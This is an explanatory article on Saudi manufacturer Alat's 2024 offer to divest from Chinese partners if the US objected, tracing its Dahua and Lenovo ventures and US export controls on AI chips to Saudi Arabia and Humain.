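# Alat's 2024 statement that it would divest from China if the United States asked

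## What Alat was and what its chief executive said

In May 2024 Amit Midha, the chief executive of the Saudi state-owned manufacturer Alat, told Bloomberg News that Alat would divest from its Chinese partnerships if they became a problem for the United States. Martin (2026) reported in *Saudi’s $100 billion electronics fund removes head, drops chip ambitions* that Alat's owner dismissed Midha early in 2026 and that Alat dropped its plans to make chips. The Chinese computer maker Lenovo, still Alat's partner, had shown its first Saudi-made laptop in Riyadh by September 2026, according to Hommadi (2026) in *Lenovo set to begin Saudi production in late 2026*.

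Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman announced Alat on 1 February 2024, and the company launched publicly in Riyadh on 20 February, according to MEED. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, owns all of Alat (Al-Monitor, 2024). The crown prince chairs the PIF and, as Saudi Gazette reported at the launch, also chairs Alat.

Alat's name comes from the Arabic word for machines. Its job was to bring factories to Saudi Arabia as part of Vision 2030, the state's programme to reduce the economy's dependence on oil. It would do so mostly by investing in foreign companies or forming joint ventures with them, in return for a plant in the kingdom. At its launch it had seven business units, including semiconductors, and a list of 34 product categories. Its targets for 2030 were 39,000 direct jobs and a contribution of $9.3 billion to the non-oil economy. Its first four partners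 were SoftBank of Japan, the American air-conditioning maker Carrier, the Saudi traffic-technology company Tahakom and Dahua, a Chinese maker of surveillance equipment.

The press usually associates Alat with $100 billion, described either as money it plans to invest or as capital behind it. In its February release, Alat (2024) wrote that it "will invest US$100 billion by 2030". Bloomberg's *Saudi Arabia Taps Former Dell Executive to Run $100 Billion Firm* (2024) described a firm "backed by $100 billion in capital" from the PIF. A company can plan to invest that much over six years without already having the money. The largest investment that Martin singled out two years later was $2 billion, in Lenovo.

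Midha previously ran the Asia-Pacific and Japan business of the American computer maker Dell, covering more than 40 countries, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Board of Directors of Alat Company Appoints Amit Midha as CEO*. He joined Alat in February 2023, according to his MWC Barcelona profile, a year before the company became publicly known. He had also held senior posts in China. The biography he supplied to the Milken Institute, the think tank whose conference he was attending when he spoke to Bloomberg, lists a Chinese honour, the Magnolia Gold Award. He probably knew how his remark would sound in Beijing.

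### Why Washington had leverage

Alat wanted to enter the chip industry quickly. When Alat launched, Midha said it would make a semiconductor investment before the end of 2024 and was already talking to possible partners, Martin recalled. Much of the technology Saudi Arabia wanted for chip plants and AI data centres came from American companies, and the US government could withhold it.

Its main instrument was the export licence, which is permission from the US Commerce Department to ship a controlled item to a given buyer. In August 2023 the chip designer Nvidia disclosed that Washington had started to require licences for some sales of its A100 and H100 processors, then the standard chips for training AI, to parts of the Middle East. AGBI reported that Nvidia did not name the countries. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department,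 made the requirement general in a rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The law firm ArentFox Schiff lists Saudi Arabia among 22 countries that the rule covered in addition to those under a US arms embargo. By the time Alat launched, a Saudi buyer needed Washington's approval to get the best American AI chips.

American officials extended the requirement to the countries on that list because they saw a heightened risk of diversion to China there, according to JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*. Diversion means passing controlled chips to a user barred from having them, for example if a Saudi company bought the processors and shipped them to Shenzhen. A barred Chinese company could also get much the same benefit through remote access, by renting computing power over the internet from chips that stay in Riyadh.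 Martin Chorzempa, a China specialist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, described both dangers to DW. Customs checks do not prevent remote access, and when the October 2023 rule came out, the Bureau of Industry and Security was still asking for public comments on the risks from companies that rent out computing. A year after Midha's interview, both fears were still central to the American position on Saudi Arabia, Capital Brief reported.

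The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people, rather than countries, that the Commerce Department considers a national security concern. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, nobody may export, re-export or transfer the specified items to them without a licence, which the department often refuses. The rule also covers transfers within a single country, which could matter a good deal to a manufacturer like Alat. If it had an American partner and a listed Chinese partner in the same factory, controlled parts or designs could not pass from the first to the second without a licence.

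### The demand to choose

In its article on the interview, Bloomberg cited its earlier reporting that US officials had told the Saudis to choose between Chinese and American technology in building a semiconductor industry. That report is very probably Bloomberg's 1 May 2024 article on a planned US-Saudi defence pact, published a week earlier, because the interview article links to it directly under that sentence.

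Bloomberg's report of 1 May cited unnamed people familiar with the talks. They said the crown prince would limit Chinese technology in Saudi Arabia's most sensitive networks in return for major American investments in AI and quantum computing (ArcaMax, *US and Saudis near defense pact meant to reshape Middle East*) and help with a civilian nuclear programme. According to a copy of the report that a forum user, ORAC (2024), posted the next day, Bloomberg also reported that the US had told Saudi Arabia it could not develop AI and semiconductors with American help if it kept Chinese technology.

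This is blunter than the sentence of 8 May, and broader, covering AI as well as chips. Neither Bloomberg article identified the officials who had made the demand or explained how much Chinese technology Saudi Arabia could keep and still meet it. A telephone network full of Chinese equipment, a joint venture making cameras and a few Chinese laptops in a ministry are very different things to give up. The negotiations were also unfinished. Later in May the White House called the pact "near final", and The New Arab reported that negotiators expected it to make Riyadh stop buying Chinese arms and restrict Chinese investment in the kingdom. The demand to choose, which nobody had published as a rule, is best read as an American bargaining position that Bloomberg's sources described with some confidence.

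### The interview

Bloomberg published the interview on 8 May 2024 as *Saudi Arabia’s $100 Billion AI Fund Will Divest China If US Asks* (2024), and TIME and other outlets ran the same text. Midha gave the interview on the sidelines of the Milken Institute Global Conference, a yearly gathering of investors and executives in California. Alat was a gold sponsor, and Midha was on the programme for two panels, on critical minerals and on trade in an age of deglobalisation. On 6 May, Alat (2024) used the conference to launch two more business units, Electrification and AI Infrastructure.

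Midha began his central remark by saying, "So far the requests have been to keep manufacturing and supply chains completely separate". He did not say who had made the requests, though the context points to American officials. Separation here means keeping the factories, parts and technology used with Chinese partners apart from those used with American ones. A company can do this without giving up any of its Chinese partners, though it can be expensive because it may take two production lines where one would do.

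Tsai and Chen, in *Alat fund of Saudi Arabia poised to cut China ties*, took the requests to mean complete separation from China. That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the remark. If Washington had already asked Alat to keep its manufacturing completely separate from China, Midha would have had no partnerships left to make a promise about.

His account is also milder than Bloomberg's report of a demand to choose. Both may be accurate, since American negotiators raised the choice in talks between governments and Midha may have been describing only what had reached his company. He may equally have softened his account to avoid losing a Chinese partner. His "so far" suggests that he thought the requests might grow.

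Midha then promised "we will divest" if "the partnerships with China would become a problem for the US". To divest is to sell or close an existing holding or joint venture, so he was offering much more than the separation Washington had requested.

Midha's stated condition for divesting was a problem, but Bloomberg's headline and opening sentence described it as a request, and most later coverage followed Bloomberg. A request has a sender and a date, whereas whether a partnership is a problem is a matter of judgement, and Midha did not say whose judgement would count. On a generous reading, Alat would leave as soon as it saw that Washington was unhappy, without waiting for a request. On a strict reading, it could maintain for years that no problem had arisen. Bloomberg's reporters may have heard more than they printed, so their paraphrase deserves some weight, but Midha's quoted words are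 less specific.

Midha made the offer while looking for American business. He called the US "the number one partner for us" and the leading market for AI and chips, and said Alat was seeking "trusted, secure partnerships" there. He promised that Alat would announce partnerships with two American technology companies by the end of June and would also invest alongside an American investment firm. He would not name any of them or say whether the talks were about AI, chips or both. With two American deals to announce within eight weeks, he had every reason to reassure the people who could block them. He may well have meant what he said, but he also had reason to give this audience the most accommodating version of Alat's position.

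### "We", "the fund" and "the country"

Midha said "we" and was speaking as the head of one company, but Bloomberg's first sentence has him saying that "the country" would divest from China. Other outlets repeated this. The Japan Times opened by saying that Saudi Arabia would divest. The Circuit's *Alat willing to cut China ties to win U.S. trust, CEO says* correctly named Alat in the headline, but then reported that Saudi Arabia was willing to sell its China holdings. Al-Monitor (2024) kept closer to the quotation and wrote that "the fund" would divest.

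Nothing Bloomberg quoted supports the wider claim. Midha ran only one of the companies owned by the PIF, which had about $700 billion in assets at the time. The crown prince had not spoken, though he chaired Alat's board, so a reporter might understandably take Midha to be speaking for the state. Other parts of the government were still seeking closer ties with Beijing. On 20 and 21 May the finance minister, Mohammed Aljadaan, attended meetings there and called China a major partner in the kingdom's economic transformation, according to the Saudi Ministry of Finance's *Headed by Saudi Minister of Finance, Kingdom’s Delegation Concludes Saudi-Chinese Meetings* (2024).

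Other outlets changed how strong the promise sounded. Business Insider's *Saudi Arabia's $100 billion AI and semi-chip fund says it will divest* (2024) reported that Alat had "guaranteed" it would pull out on request. Months later, GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China* described the remark as a response to being asked to choose between the United States and China. This merges Midha's condition with the demand that Bloomberg had attributed to US officials.

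The label "AI fund", used in the headlines of Bloomberg and the South China Morning Post (*Saudi Arabia AI fund Alat would divest from China if US asked*), is misleading in a different way. "Fund" is defensible because Alat did invest in other companies, but "AI" describes only a small part of its business. When the interview appeared, one of Alat's nine business units had AI in its name. That unit was two days old, and its business was making hardware such as servers, storage and networking equipment. Alat's announced Chinese venture was a plan to make surveillance products in Saudi Arabia, not the stakes in Chinese AI start-ups that a reader of the headline would picture.

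### What the promise left open

"Divesting from China" would have meant Alat pulling out of a business in Saudi Arabia. If it sold its share to the Chinese partner, the kingdom would be left with a wholly Chinese-owned factory, which the United States is unlikely to have wanted. If it closed the venture, it would lose the plant and the jobs that were the point of the deal. Midha did not say which he had in mind, or whether "the partnerships" included future ones, such as the much larger deal with Lenovo that Alat announced after the interview.

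He also did not say who would have to raise the problem. It could have been the Commerce Department, which grants licences, or the White House, which was leading the talks on the pact. An American company negotiating with Alat could also have set the same condition itself. He gave no deadline for selling and named no one who would check that a sale had taken place, or that the supply chains were separate in the meantime.

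The on-the-record interview does show that Alat's chief executive, Midha, was willing in May 2024 to tell an American audience that Chinese partnerships came second. Going back on that later would do Alat some harm in Washington. But the remark put Alat under no legal duty, and its board could have overruled Midha at any time. Within two years he was no longer chief executive. The remark is also not evidence of an agreement. In the same article, Bloomberg described an agreement under which G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, had accepted American terms on Chinese technology, but it reported none for Alat.

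Bloomberg quoted no American or Saudi official in response to Midha, and no public reply from either government has come to light. This silence is weak evidence of indifference, because the two governments were negotiating a defence pact and could have replied privately. Reporters did not ask about Alat or Saudi Arabia at the regular briefings of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) on 8, 9 and 10 May. Bloomberg's correspondent asked on 8 May about the Philippines and a new ambassador to India. The ministry came closest to a response on 10 May, after the US had added 37 Chinese organisations to the Entity List, when its spokesman, Lin Jian, objected to American "abuse" of the list and said that cutting supply chains served nobody's interests.

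## What Alat did with its Chinese partners

When Midha promised to divest, Alat had announced only one Chinese partnership, an 11-week-old venture with the camera maker Dahua. Three weeks later it announced a second one, ten times as large, with Lenovo. Nobody has reported that Alat has left either.

### The Dahua venture

On 20 February 2024, the day Alat announced its first four partnerships, Midha and senior Dahua executives attended the signing of a joint venture, Alat AIVisio Technology. Dahua (2024) put the total investment at $200 million and described the planned factory as its first overseas. The factory would make networked cameras and related systems for cities and businesses, and Midha hoped to sell them both in the kingdom and abroad. Dahua said in Arab News' *Dahua Technology forms JV with PIF-owned Alat in tech push* that production would start with CCTV equipment for individual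 projects and later expand to the products it sells through distributors.

By then Dahua had been on the Entity List for more than four years. The Commerce Department announced on 7 October 2019 that it was adding 28 Chinese organisations, including Dahua and its rival Hikvision, over China's repression of Muslim minorities, according to SDM's *Hikvision and Dahua Added To U.S. Government's Entity List* (2019). Dahua protested and asked the US government to reconsider.

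This blacklisting is sometimes wrongly dated to 2022, possibly because of a separate decision in November of that year. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves communications equipment for the American market, then moved to stop authorising new Dahua surveillance equipment. Such equipment was already on the FCC's Covered List, which the FCC's *National Security Advisory No. 2025-01* (2025) describes as a register of products that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. A 2018 defence law had already barred federal agencies from buying Dahua's video equipment.

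These measures restrict what American firms can sell to Dahua and what Dahua can sell in America. They did not make it illegal for a Saudi company to build a factory with Dahua, but they make Midha's promise harder to interpret. He spoke of divesting if Chinese partnerships "would become" a problem for the United States, and by any ordinary standard Dahua already was one. He presumably meant a problem that American officials had raised with Alat, and thought that keeping supply chains separate was enough to satisfy them for the time being. If so, having a partner on a US blacklist did not meet his condition, and it is hard to see what would have met it short of a direct demand.

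Alat seems to have known its partnership with Dahua was delicate. In its 20 February release on the four partnerships, Alat described AIVisio as a "secure and compliant" business, a phrase it did not use for its ventures with SoftBank, Carrier or Tahakom. Alat's formal partner was a Dahua subsidiary, Dahua Europe B.V., according to Security Systems News' *Alat and Dahua partner on products and solutions for Saudi Arabia*. At the time, Entity List restrictions did not automatically apply to a listed company's separately incorporated subsidiaries, though exporters still had to make sure goods did not reach the parent. The subsidiary may equally have been chosen for tax reasons or convenience.

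It is doubtful that AIVisio ever made a camera. There are no known reports of a finished factory, a first product, or the partners closing the venture. The most useful evidence is in Dahua's *2025 Semi-Annual Report* (2025), where the note on long-term equity investments lists 12 associates and joint ventures for the first half of 2025 but not AIVisio. Dahua also reported no major overseas assets. It reported investing about 3 million yuan (roughly $400,000) in those six months, compared with 94 million yuan (about $13 million) in the first half of 2024, when it signed the Saudi deal. Neither sum would cover a large share of a $200 million project.

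These figures are inconclusive because they leave out the second half of 2024 and because Dahua would have counted AIVisio as a subsidiary, not a joint venture, if it controlled the company. Still, Dahua seems unlikely to have had a large Saudi factory well under way 16 months after the signing.

If the project did stall, American pressure is only one possible reason. Alat also planned to open a robot factory with SoftBank by December 2024, and no US blacklist restricted that project. When Martin reviewed Alat's deals in April 2026, he could cite only a "slightly cryptic" update on the factory from SoftBank's chief executive.

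### The Lenovo deal

On 29 May 2024, three weeks after Bloomberg published the interview, Lenovo announced that Alat would invest $2 billion in it. Companies usually take months to negotiate a deal of that size, so Midha almost certainly knew it was coming when he told Bloomberg that Alat would put the United States first.

Alat and Lenovo signed two separate agreements, according to *Lenovo in Strategic Collaboration and $2 Billion Bond Issuance* (2024), a notice from Lenovo's lawyers, Cleary Gottlieb. In one, Alat agreed to buy bonds from Lenovo. The other was a framework for working together, under which Lenovo would open a regional headquarters in Riyadh and a Saudi factory for PCs and servers. Alat also gained the right to propose a director for Lenovo's board.

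The bonds were a three-year loan to Lenovo. They were "zero-coupon", meaning that Lenovo pays no interest, and "convertible", meaning that Alat can take Lenovo shares at a price fixed in advance instead of getting its money back. *Lenovo to Sell USD2 Billion of Convertible Bonds to Saudi Wealth Fund* (Tang, 2024) gave the initial conversion price as HK$10.42 a share. At about 7.8 Hong Kong dollars to the US dollar, $2 billion would convert into about 1.5 billion shares. Lenovo already had some 12.4 billion shares, so Alat would end up with 10.8% of the new total of 13.9 billion. The article misprints the number of new shares as 1.5 million, which would be worth only about $2 million at that price.

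The conversion price was 11.8% below Lenovo's closing price the day before, whereas for convertible bonds it is more often above the market price. The shares Alat could claim were already worth almost $2.3 billion, which helps explain why it was willing to lend without interest.

Until Alat converts the bonds, it is a lender, not a shareholder. EnterpriseAM's *First batch of Saudi-made Lenovo devices slated for 2026 release* (2026) reported that the deal gave Alat a 12% stake, but that figure is 1.5 billion shares as a percentage of Lenovo's existing shares, before the new ones are counted. No report of a conversion has come to light.

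This arrangement makes it easy for Alat to end its financial interest in Lenovo. The partners completed the deal in January 2025, so the bonds fall due around January 2028. Alat could take the cash then without having to give China as the reason, or it could sell the bonds sooner. In either case the factory agreement might well continue, and it is unclear whether the US government would then consider Alat to have divested.

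Tang reported that Lenovo planned to use the money mainly to repay debt, and the rest for working capital and general purposes. The $2 billion therefore strengthened the finances of a Beijing-based company rather than serving as a budget for the Riyadh factory. In return, Lenovo agreed to manufacture in Saudi Arabia. Alat made this large new commitment to a Chinese partner just after offering to give up its Chinese partnerships.

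### Why Lenovo was easier to defend in Washington

Unlike Dahua, Lenovo was not on the US Entity List, so American companies could sell it ordinary processors and software without the licences that Dahua needed. US security reviewers had cleared its purchase of IBM's personal computer business in 2005, and of IBM's smaller server business and the phone maker Motorola Mobility in 2014. Lenovo sells computers to American customers and has a factory in the United States. It has met some suspicion there, and in 2006 the State Department decided to keep Lenovo machines off its classified networks, but that decision was much narrower than a general restriction on trade.

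The factory's server line is the part of the deal closest to the export controls on AI chips. EnterpriseAM reported that Lenovo intends the servers to meet demand for AI and digital infrastructure. Laptops with standard processors raise few export questions, but servers containing the most advanced American AI chips would need the US government's permission, no matter who assembled them in Riyadh.

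The "completely separate" supply chains that Midha had described also seem hard to achieve inside a Lenovo factory, because a typical Lenovo laptop combines Chinese and American technology. It has an Intel or AMD processor and runs Microsoft Windows. Alat could at most keep the Lenovo plant separate from any factories it built with American partners. Neither Alat nor Lenovo has published a plan for doing so.

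No US official appears to have publicly objected to the deal. When Lenovo announced the deal's completion, it said it had received "all regulatory approvals required" but did not name any regulator. American banks and law firms worked for both sides: Citi and Cleary Gottlieb for Lenovo, and Morgan Stanley and Latham & Watkins for Alat. These firms probably did not expect the US government to treat the deal as hostile.

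Private objections would be much harder to detect. The public knows about the earlier American requests to Alat only because Midha mentioned them in an interview. If officials later asked Alat to delay the Lenovo deal or limit what the factory could make, neither side had to disclose the request. Midha's promise depended on Washington asking, and public announcements can establish that Alat signed the deal and kept to it, but not whether Washington ever asked it not to.

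### The two American partnerships

Midha had also told Bloomberg that Alat would announce partnerships with two American technology companies by the end of June 2024. No such announcement from those weeks has been found. The big technology partnership Alat announced before the deadline was with Lenovo.

Alat had already announced a partnership with Carrier, the American air-conditioning maker, on 20 February, 11 weeks before the interview, with plans for a factory and research centre that would create more than 5,000 jobs. When Martin listed Alat's main deals two years later, he mentioned air conditioners, robots, surveillance equipment, Lenovo and the German lift maker TK Elevator, but no new American technology partner.

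Alat may have done better at keeping Midha's separate promise to invest alongside an American investment firm. When Alat invested in the lift maker TK Elevator, the company's main owners were Advent, an American private equity firm, and Cinven, a British one. It is unclear whether Midha had this investment in mind.

Alat may have reached agreements with American companies that it never made public, or the talks may have failed for commercial reasons. If no American companies became partners, Alat had much less to gain from giving up its existing Chinese partners.

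### The factory in Riyadh

Lenovo and Alat announced on 8 January 2025 that the deal had closed, and they broke ground on the factory in February. Lenovo said it would make millions of laptops and desktops, as well as servers, on a 200,000-square-metre site in a logistics zone 15 minutes from Riyadh's airport. It planned to start production in 2026. The companies forecast up to 15,000 direct jobs and 45,000 indirect ones.

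The company forecasts made at the groundbreaking suggest that Alat had come to depend heavily on Lenovo, though such forecasts tend to be generous. The partnership alone would supply more than a third of the 39,000 direct jobs Alat was aiming for by 2030. Divesting would have cost Alat much more in 2025 than in May 2024, when its only announced Chinese venture was a $200 million plan for cameras.

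Lenovo's executives later gave more modest figures for the factory's early years. Tarek Alangari, who runs Lenovo's business in the region, put investment in the first phase at more than 2 billion riyals, or about $530 million, EnterpriseAM reported. He hoped the factory would make 2 million devices a year within 18 to 24 months. A later phase could raise that to 8 million if demand was sufficient, and he suggested the plant might eventually supply Britain and Germany as well as the Gulf and Turkey.

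### Midha's dismissal and the end of the chip plans

The PIF removed Midha early in 2026. Martin broke the story in Semafor on 8 April, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter who linked the dismissal to a wider review of Saudi spending. That review had already led the kingdom to cancel some of its most ambitious projects. Muhammad Nasser Aldawood, the PIF's head of industrials and mining, became acting chief executive, which Alat's spokesperson confirmed. Midha did not respond to Martin's requests for comment.

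Alat also dropped its plans to invest in chip production, reassigned its semiconductor team and laid off some staff. The same people told Martin that several attempts to invest in chipmakers or bring chip plants to the kingdom had failed because of competition from other countries. Governments in Asia, Europe and the United States had all tried to attract chip factories after the pandemic. These factories typically cost tens of billions of dollars and often need large subsidies, and Saudi Arabia would have had to outbid the other governments while it was looking for savings.

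None of Martin's sources blamed China or American pressure. Alat's Chinese ties may have put off some American or Asian chipmakers, who would have had to consider export controls, but nobody has reported that this happened. The changes came before the war in which Iranian attacks damaged industrial plants and data centres around the Gulf, so the war cannot explain them.

The end of Alat's chip plans weakened one source of Washington's leverage over the company, since a maker of laptops and lifts has less need for restricted American technology than a company trying to build chip plants. Saudi Arabia as a whole still needed that technology. According to Martin's sources, Alat was moving resources intended for chips to the kingdom's newer plan to become a data-centre hub, which depends on the kind of AI processors that Humain, another PIF company, was buying from America.

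Alat gave no sign that it was reconsidering its Chinese partners. Its spokesperson told Martin that its "operations, partnerships, and strategic direction remain firmly in place". The spokesperson gave this general assurance after a change of leadership and did not mention Dahua or Lenovo. It is better evidence that Alat kept its partnership with Lenovo, where construction was going ahead, than that it kept AIVisio, which may have existed mainly on paper.

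Lenovo opened its Riyadh headquarters that month. It presented its first Saudi-made laptop at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh, on 31 August 2026, and Telecompaper's *Lenovo presents first laptop manufactured in Saudi Arabia* (2026) described it as one of the new facility's first products. At the presentation, Aldawood praised the strength of a long-term partnership, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *لينوفو" تكشف أول حاسوب محمول مصنع في السعودية* (2026). He also stressed that the industrial skills and knowledge the two companies were developing should stay in Saudi Arabia. He is not known to have publicly repeated or withdrawn Midha's offer to divest.

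Salman Faqeeh, who runs Lenovo's Saudi business, told Hommadi that large-scale production would begin late in 2026, and Al Eqtisadiah reported that it would cover only a limited number of products at first. Lenovo plans to make laptops, desktops, servers and Motorola phones at the factory, which would be its first to produce all four and its largest outside China. In mid-September Alangari said that the factory would start making and exporting the phones in December, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تستعد لبدء تصنيع وتصدير هواتف ذكية ديسمبر المقبل* (2026). As of 5 December, no confirmation had been found that commercial production had begun.

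## What Washington required before selling AI chips

In November 2025 the US government approved a large sale of AI chips to Saudi Arabia's Humain, a PIF company that did not exist when Midha spoke to Bloomberg. The publicly known conditions cover chip security and the buyer's equipment and customers. None requires a Saudi company to sell a Chinese holding, and none mentions Alat.

### The 2023 licence requirement

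In August 2023, Nvidia disclosed a licence requirement that covered "certain customers" as well as regions, according to the filing quoted in Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia’s sales of AI chips*. Gulf News' *US to boost Saudi AI chip access even as China issues linger* later included Saudi Arabia among the countries that had needed licences since 2023.

In its general rule of October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also adopted a presumption of approval for Saudi Arabia and other countries not under a US arms embargo, meaning that officials should grant a licence unless they found a reason to refuse. The presumption did not apply to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China or another embargoed country. On paper, a Saudi company did not have to break with China to get a licence, but a Chinese company operating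 in Riyadh was at a disadvantage.

The King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, near Jeddah, is a good example of what worried American officials. It expected to receive 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2023, and about 20% of its students and 34% of its postdoctoral researchers were Chinese, according to DW's *US-China 'tech war'* (2023). Selling any Chinese investments it had would not have changed who used the university's computers.

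Owen Daniels of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, told DW that he did not see the controls as a way to pressure Gulf governments in larger negotiations, such as those on the US-Saudi defence pact. By May 2024 that view looked out of date, because Bloomberg was reporting that American help with AI was part of the same talks.

### Slower licences, then signs of loosening

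On 31 May 2024, about three weeks after Midha's interview, Bloomberg reported that US officials had slowed licensing of AI chip exports to the Middle East while they reviewed the national security risks of AI development there. Al-Monitor's *US reportedly slows AI chip exports to Mideast* covered this alongside Midha's offer to divest and news of a Saudi investment in the Chinese AI company Zhipu.

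Nothing indicates that Lenovo's deal with Alat, announced only two days earlier, caused the slowdown. Bloomberg's unnamed sources described a review of the whole region, and the delays had probably begun before the Lenovo announcement. The Commerce Department does not publish pending applications, so no official document confirms the report. If the report was accurate, Midha's offer had not brought Saudi Arabia quick relief from the delays.

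By September, the US was considering whether to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to Saudi Arabia, according to people who spoke to Semafor during a government AI summit in Riyadh (*US closer to green lighting Nvidia chips for Saudi Arabia*, 2024). One of them said the Saudi government expected to receive H200s, then Nvidia's most advanced chips on the market. Employees of the Saudi Data and AI Authority said the country was working to meet American security demands.

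People familiar with Saudi policy also told Semafor that the government had taken unspecified steps to limit its dealings with Chinese firms, while keeping the option of turning to China if Washington cut the kingdom off. Few Chinese companies had stands at the summit, though Huawei and Alibaba did. Semafor's Reed Albergotti wrote that Saudi Arabia was "essentially being asked to cut tech ties with China" in return for the chips. He presented this as his own view, and no official he quoted described the demand that way.

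That autumn, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let foreign data centre operators that passed a government review receive controlled American chips without applying for a licence for each shipment. Saudi officials had meanwhile begun negotiating their own agreement with the Biden administration. Gulf News, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the officials abandoned those talks after Donald Trump won the presidential election in November.

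### The AI diffusion rule

On 15 January 2025, in Biden's last week in office, BIS published a much broader system of controls, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers, with easier terms for close allies. PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains* lists 18 favoured foreign destinations, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan but not Saudi Arabia.

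The Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule before it made much difference to Saudi buyers. On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that the Commerce Department had begun to rescind it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). This left the 2023 licence requirement in place for Saudi Arabia. BIS did not formally remove most of the diffusion rule from its regulations until November 2026.

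BIS also issued three guidance documents that day. The first two covered the use of American chips to train AI models and diversion, respectively. The third explained how China's own advanced chips could fall under a general ban on dealing in goods connected with an export violation. A company that put Huawei's AI processors in a data centre outside China could therefore violate American law.

### Trump's visit and the choice of Humain

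Trump arrived in Riyadh on the day BIS announced the withdrawal. Gulf News reported that the two governments had reached an early-stage agreement on chips but were still working out the details. Diversion and remote access remained the main American concerns, and one provision under discussion would have let the US government control access to data centres containing American chips.

The negotiators also discussed "data embassies", data centres in Saudi Arabia that would follow a foreign country's laws instead of local data-protection rules. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had written the week before that the US should permit legitimate sales to partners that accepted reasonable security conditions. None of the provisions in the report concerned Saudi investments in China or Alat's joint ventures.

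The PIF launched Humain that same week to develop AI and run the data centres behind it. NVIDIA listed among its achievements for the quarter a partnership with Humain to build "AI factories", its term for large AI data centres, in Saudi Arabia. Alat had set up an AI Infrastructure unit a year earlier, but it was meant to manufacture equipment such as servers.

Humain needed American licences, while Alat had signed the deals with Dahua and Lenovo. This division of work was convenient, whether or not the PIF intended it, because Alat could keep its Chinese partners even if Washington imposed strict terms on Humain. The two companies had the same owner, however, and American officials could have asked about both.

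### Humain's promise on Huawei

In October 2025, while Humain was waiting for approval, its chief executive, Tareq Amin, gave an interview at an investment conference in Riyadh. He said he was confident that the US would clear the sale because Humain had given American officials detailed guarantees, including a promise not to buy equipment from Huawei. "I will never do that," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025).

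Like Midha, Amin spoke publicly while he wanted something from Washington. But his promise was much easier to check, because he named the supplier and said that Humain had already given the assurance to the US government, whereas Midha had described what Alat would do if a problem arose. Amin's promise was also narrower, since it covered what Humain would buy and did not commit Humain to sell anything or prevent other Saudi companies from using Huawei. It is unclear whether American officials had demanded the guarantee or Humain had volunteered it.

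### What Humain was allowed to buy

The Commerce Department approved chip sales to Humain and the Abu Dhabi company G42 on 19 November 2025 (Pietsch 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Each company could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, AI chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The department made the approvals conditional on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*).

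The statement did not list those requirements but said that BIS was "engaging with the companies" about them, so the department may have announced the approvals before settling every detail. Two months later, in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, Soliman (2026) was still urging the government to publish the requirements so that chipmakers and data-centre operators would know what to expect.

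Humain wanted far more than the 35,000 chips approved. Earlier on the day of the approval, it had announced a plan to buy up to 600,000 from Nvidia (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*), so the approval covered about 6% of that maximum. Soliman estimated that a gigawatt of computing capacity needs roughly 500,000 chips, so 35,000 would fill a data centre of about 70 megawatts. During the same visit to Washington by the crown prince, Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain. By approving a small part of the plan, the US government kept a good deal of leverage over Humain's later purchases.

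On 22 October 2026 Humain announced that it would expand its deal with Nvidia by about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts. It planned to begin installing Blackwell Ultra chips, the family that includes the GB300, before the end of the year and the newer Vera Rubin systems in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). Fifty of the 84 megawatts were for an American customer that Humain did not name, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

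It is unclear whether these chips count towards the 35,000 approved in 2025. Their number is low enough to fit within that limit, but the approval was for the "equivalent" of 35,000 GB300s, which suggests that a faster chip would use up more of the allowance. Humain may need further licences for the later phases, and would certainly need them for most of the 600,000.

The United Arab Emirates had received broader relief by then. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*, reported that on 10 July 2026 the US loosened its controls on exports of AI chips, military equipment and satellites to the country. Freifeld linked the decision to the Emirates' growing role in American strategy towards Iran. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found it unclear what the US had got in return. No similar change is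 known for Saudi Arabia. A Gulf country's access to chips evidently depends on more than its ties with China.

### The rule on Chinese customers

American rules had long made it hard for Chinese companies to install advanced American chips in their own data centres abroad. When BIS relaxed its policy on some sales to China in January 2026, it kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies in third countries, according to the rule in the Federal Register. This might affect Lenovo's plan to make servers in Riyadh if the servers contain such chips, though a factory that assembles servers for other companies may not count as the end user.

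It was much easier for Chinese companies to rent American chips than to buy them. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that its regulations did not cover providing computing power over the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Saudi data centre could therefore let a Chinese company use American chips that the company could not have imported, unless the data centre's own licence terms forbade it.

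A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 largely closed this gap. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around its restrictions. Anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring advanced AI chips anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule applies to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and to their foreign subsidiaries.

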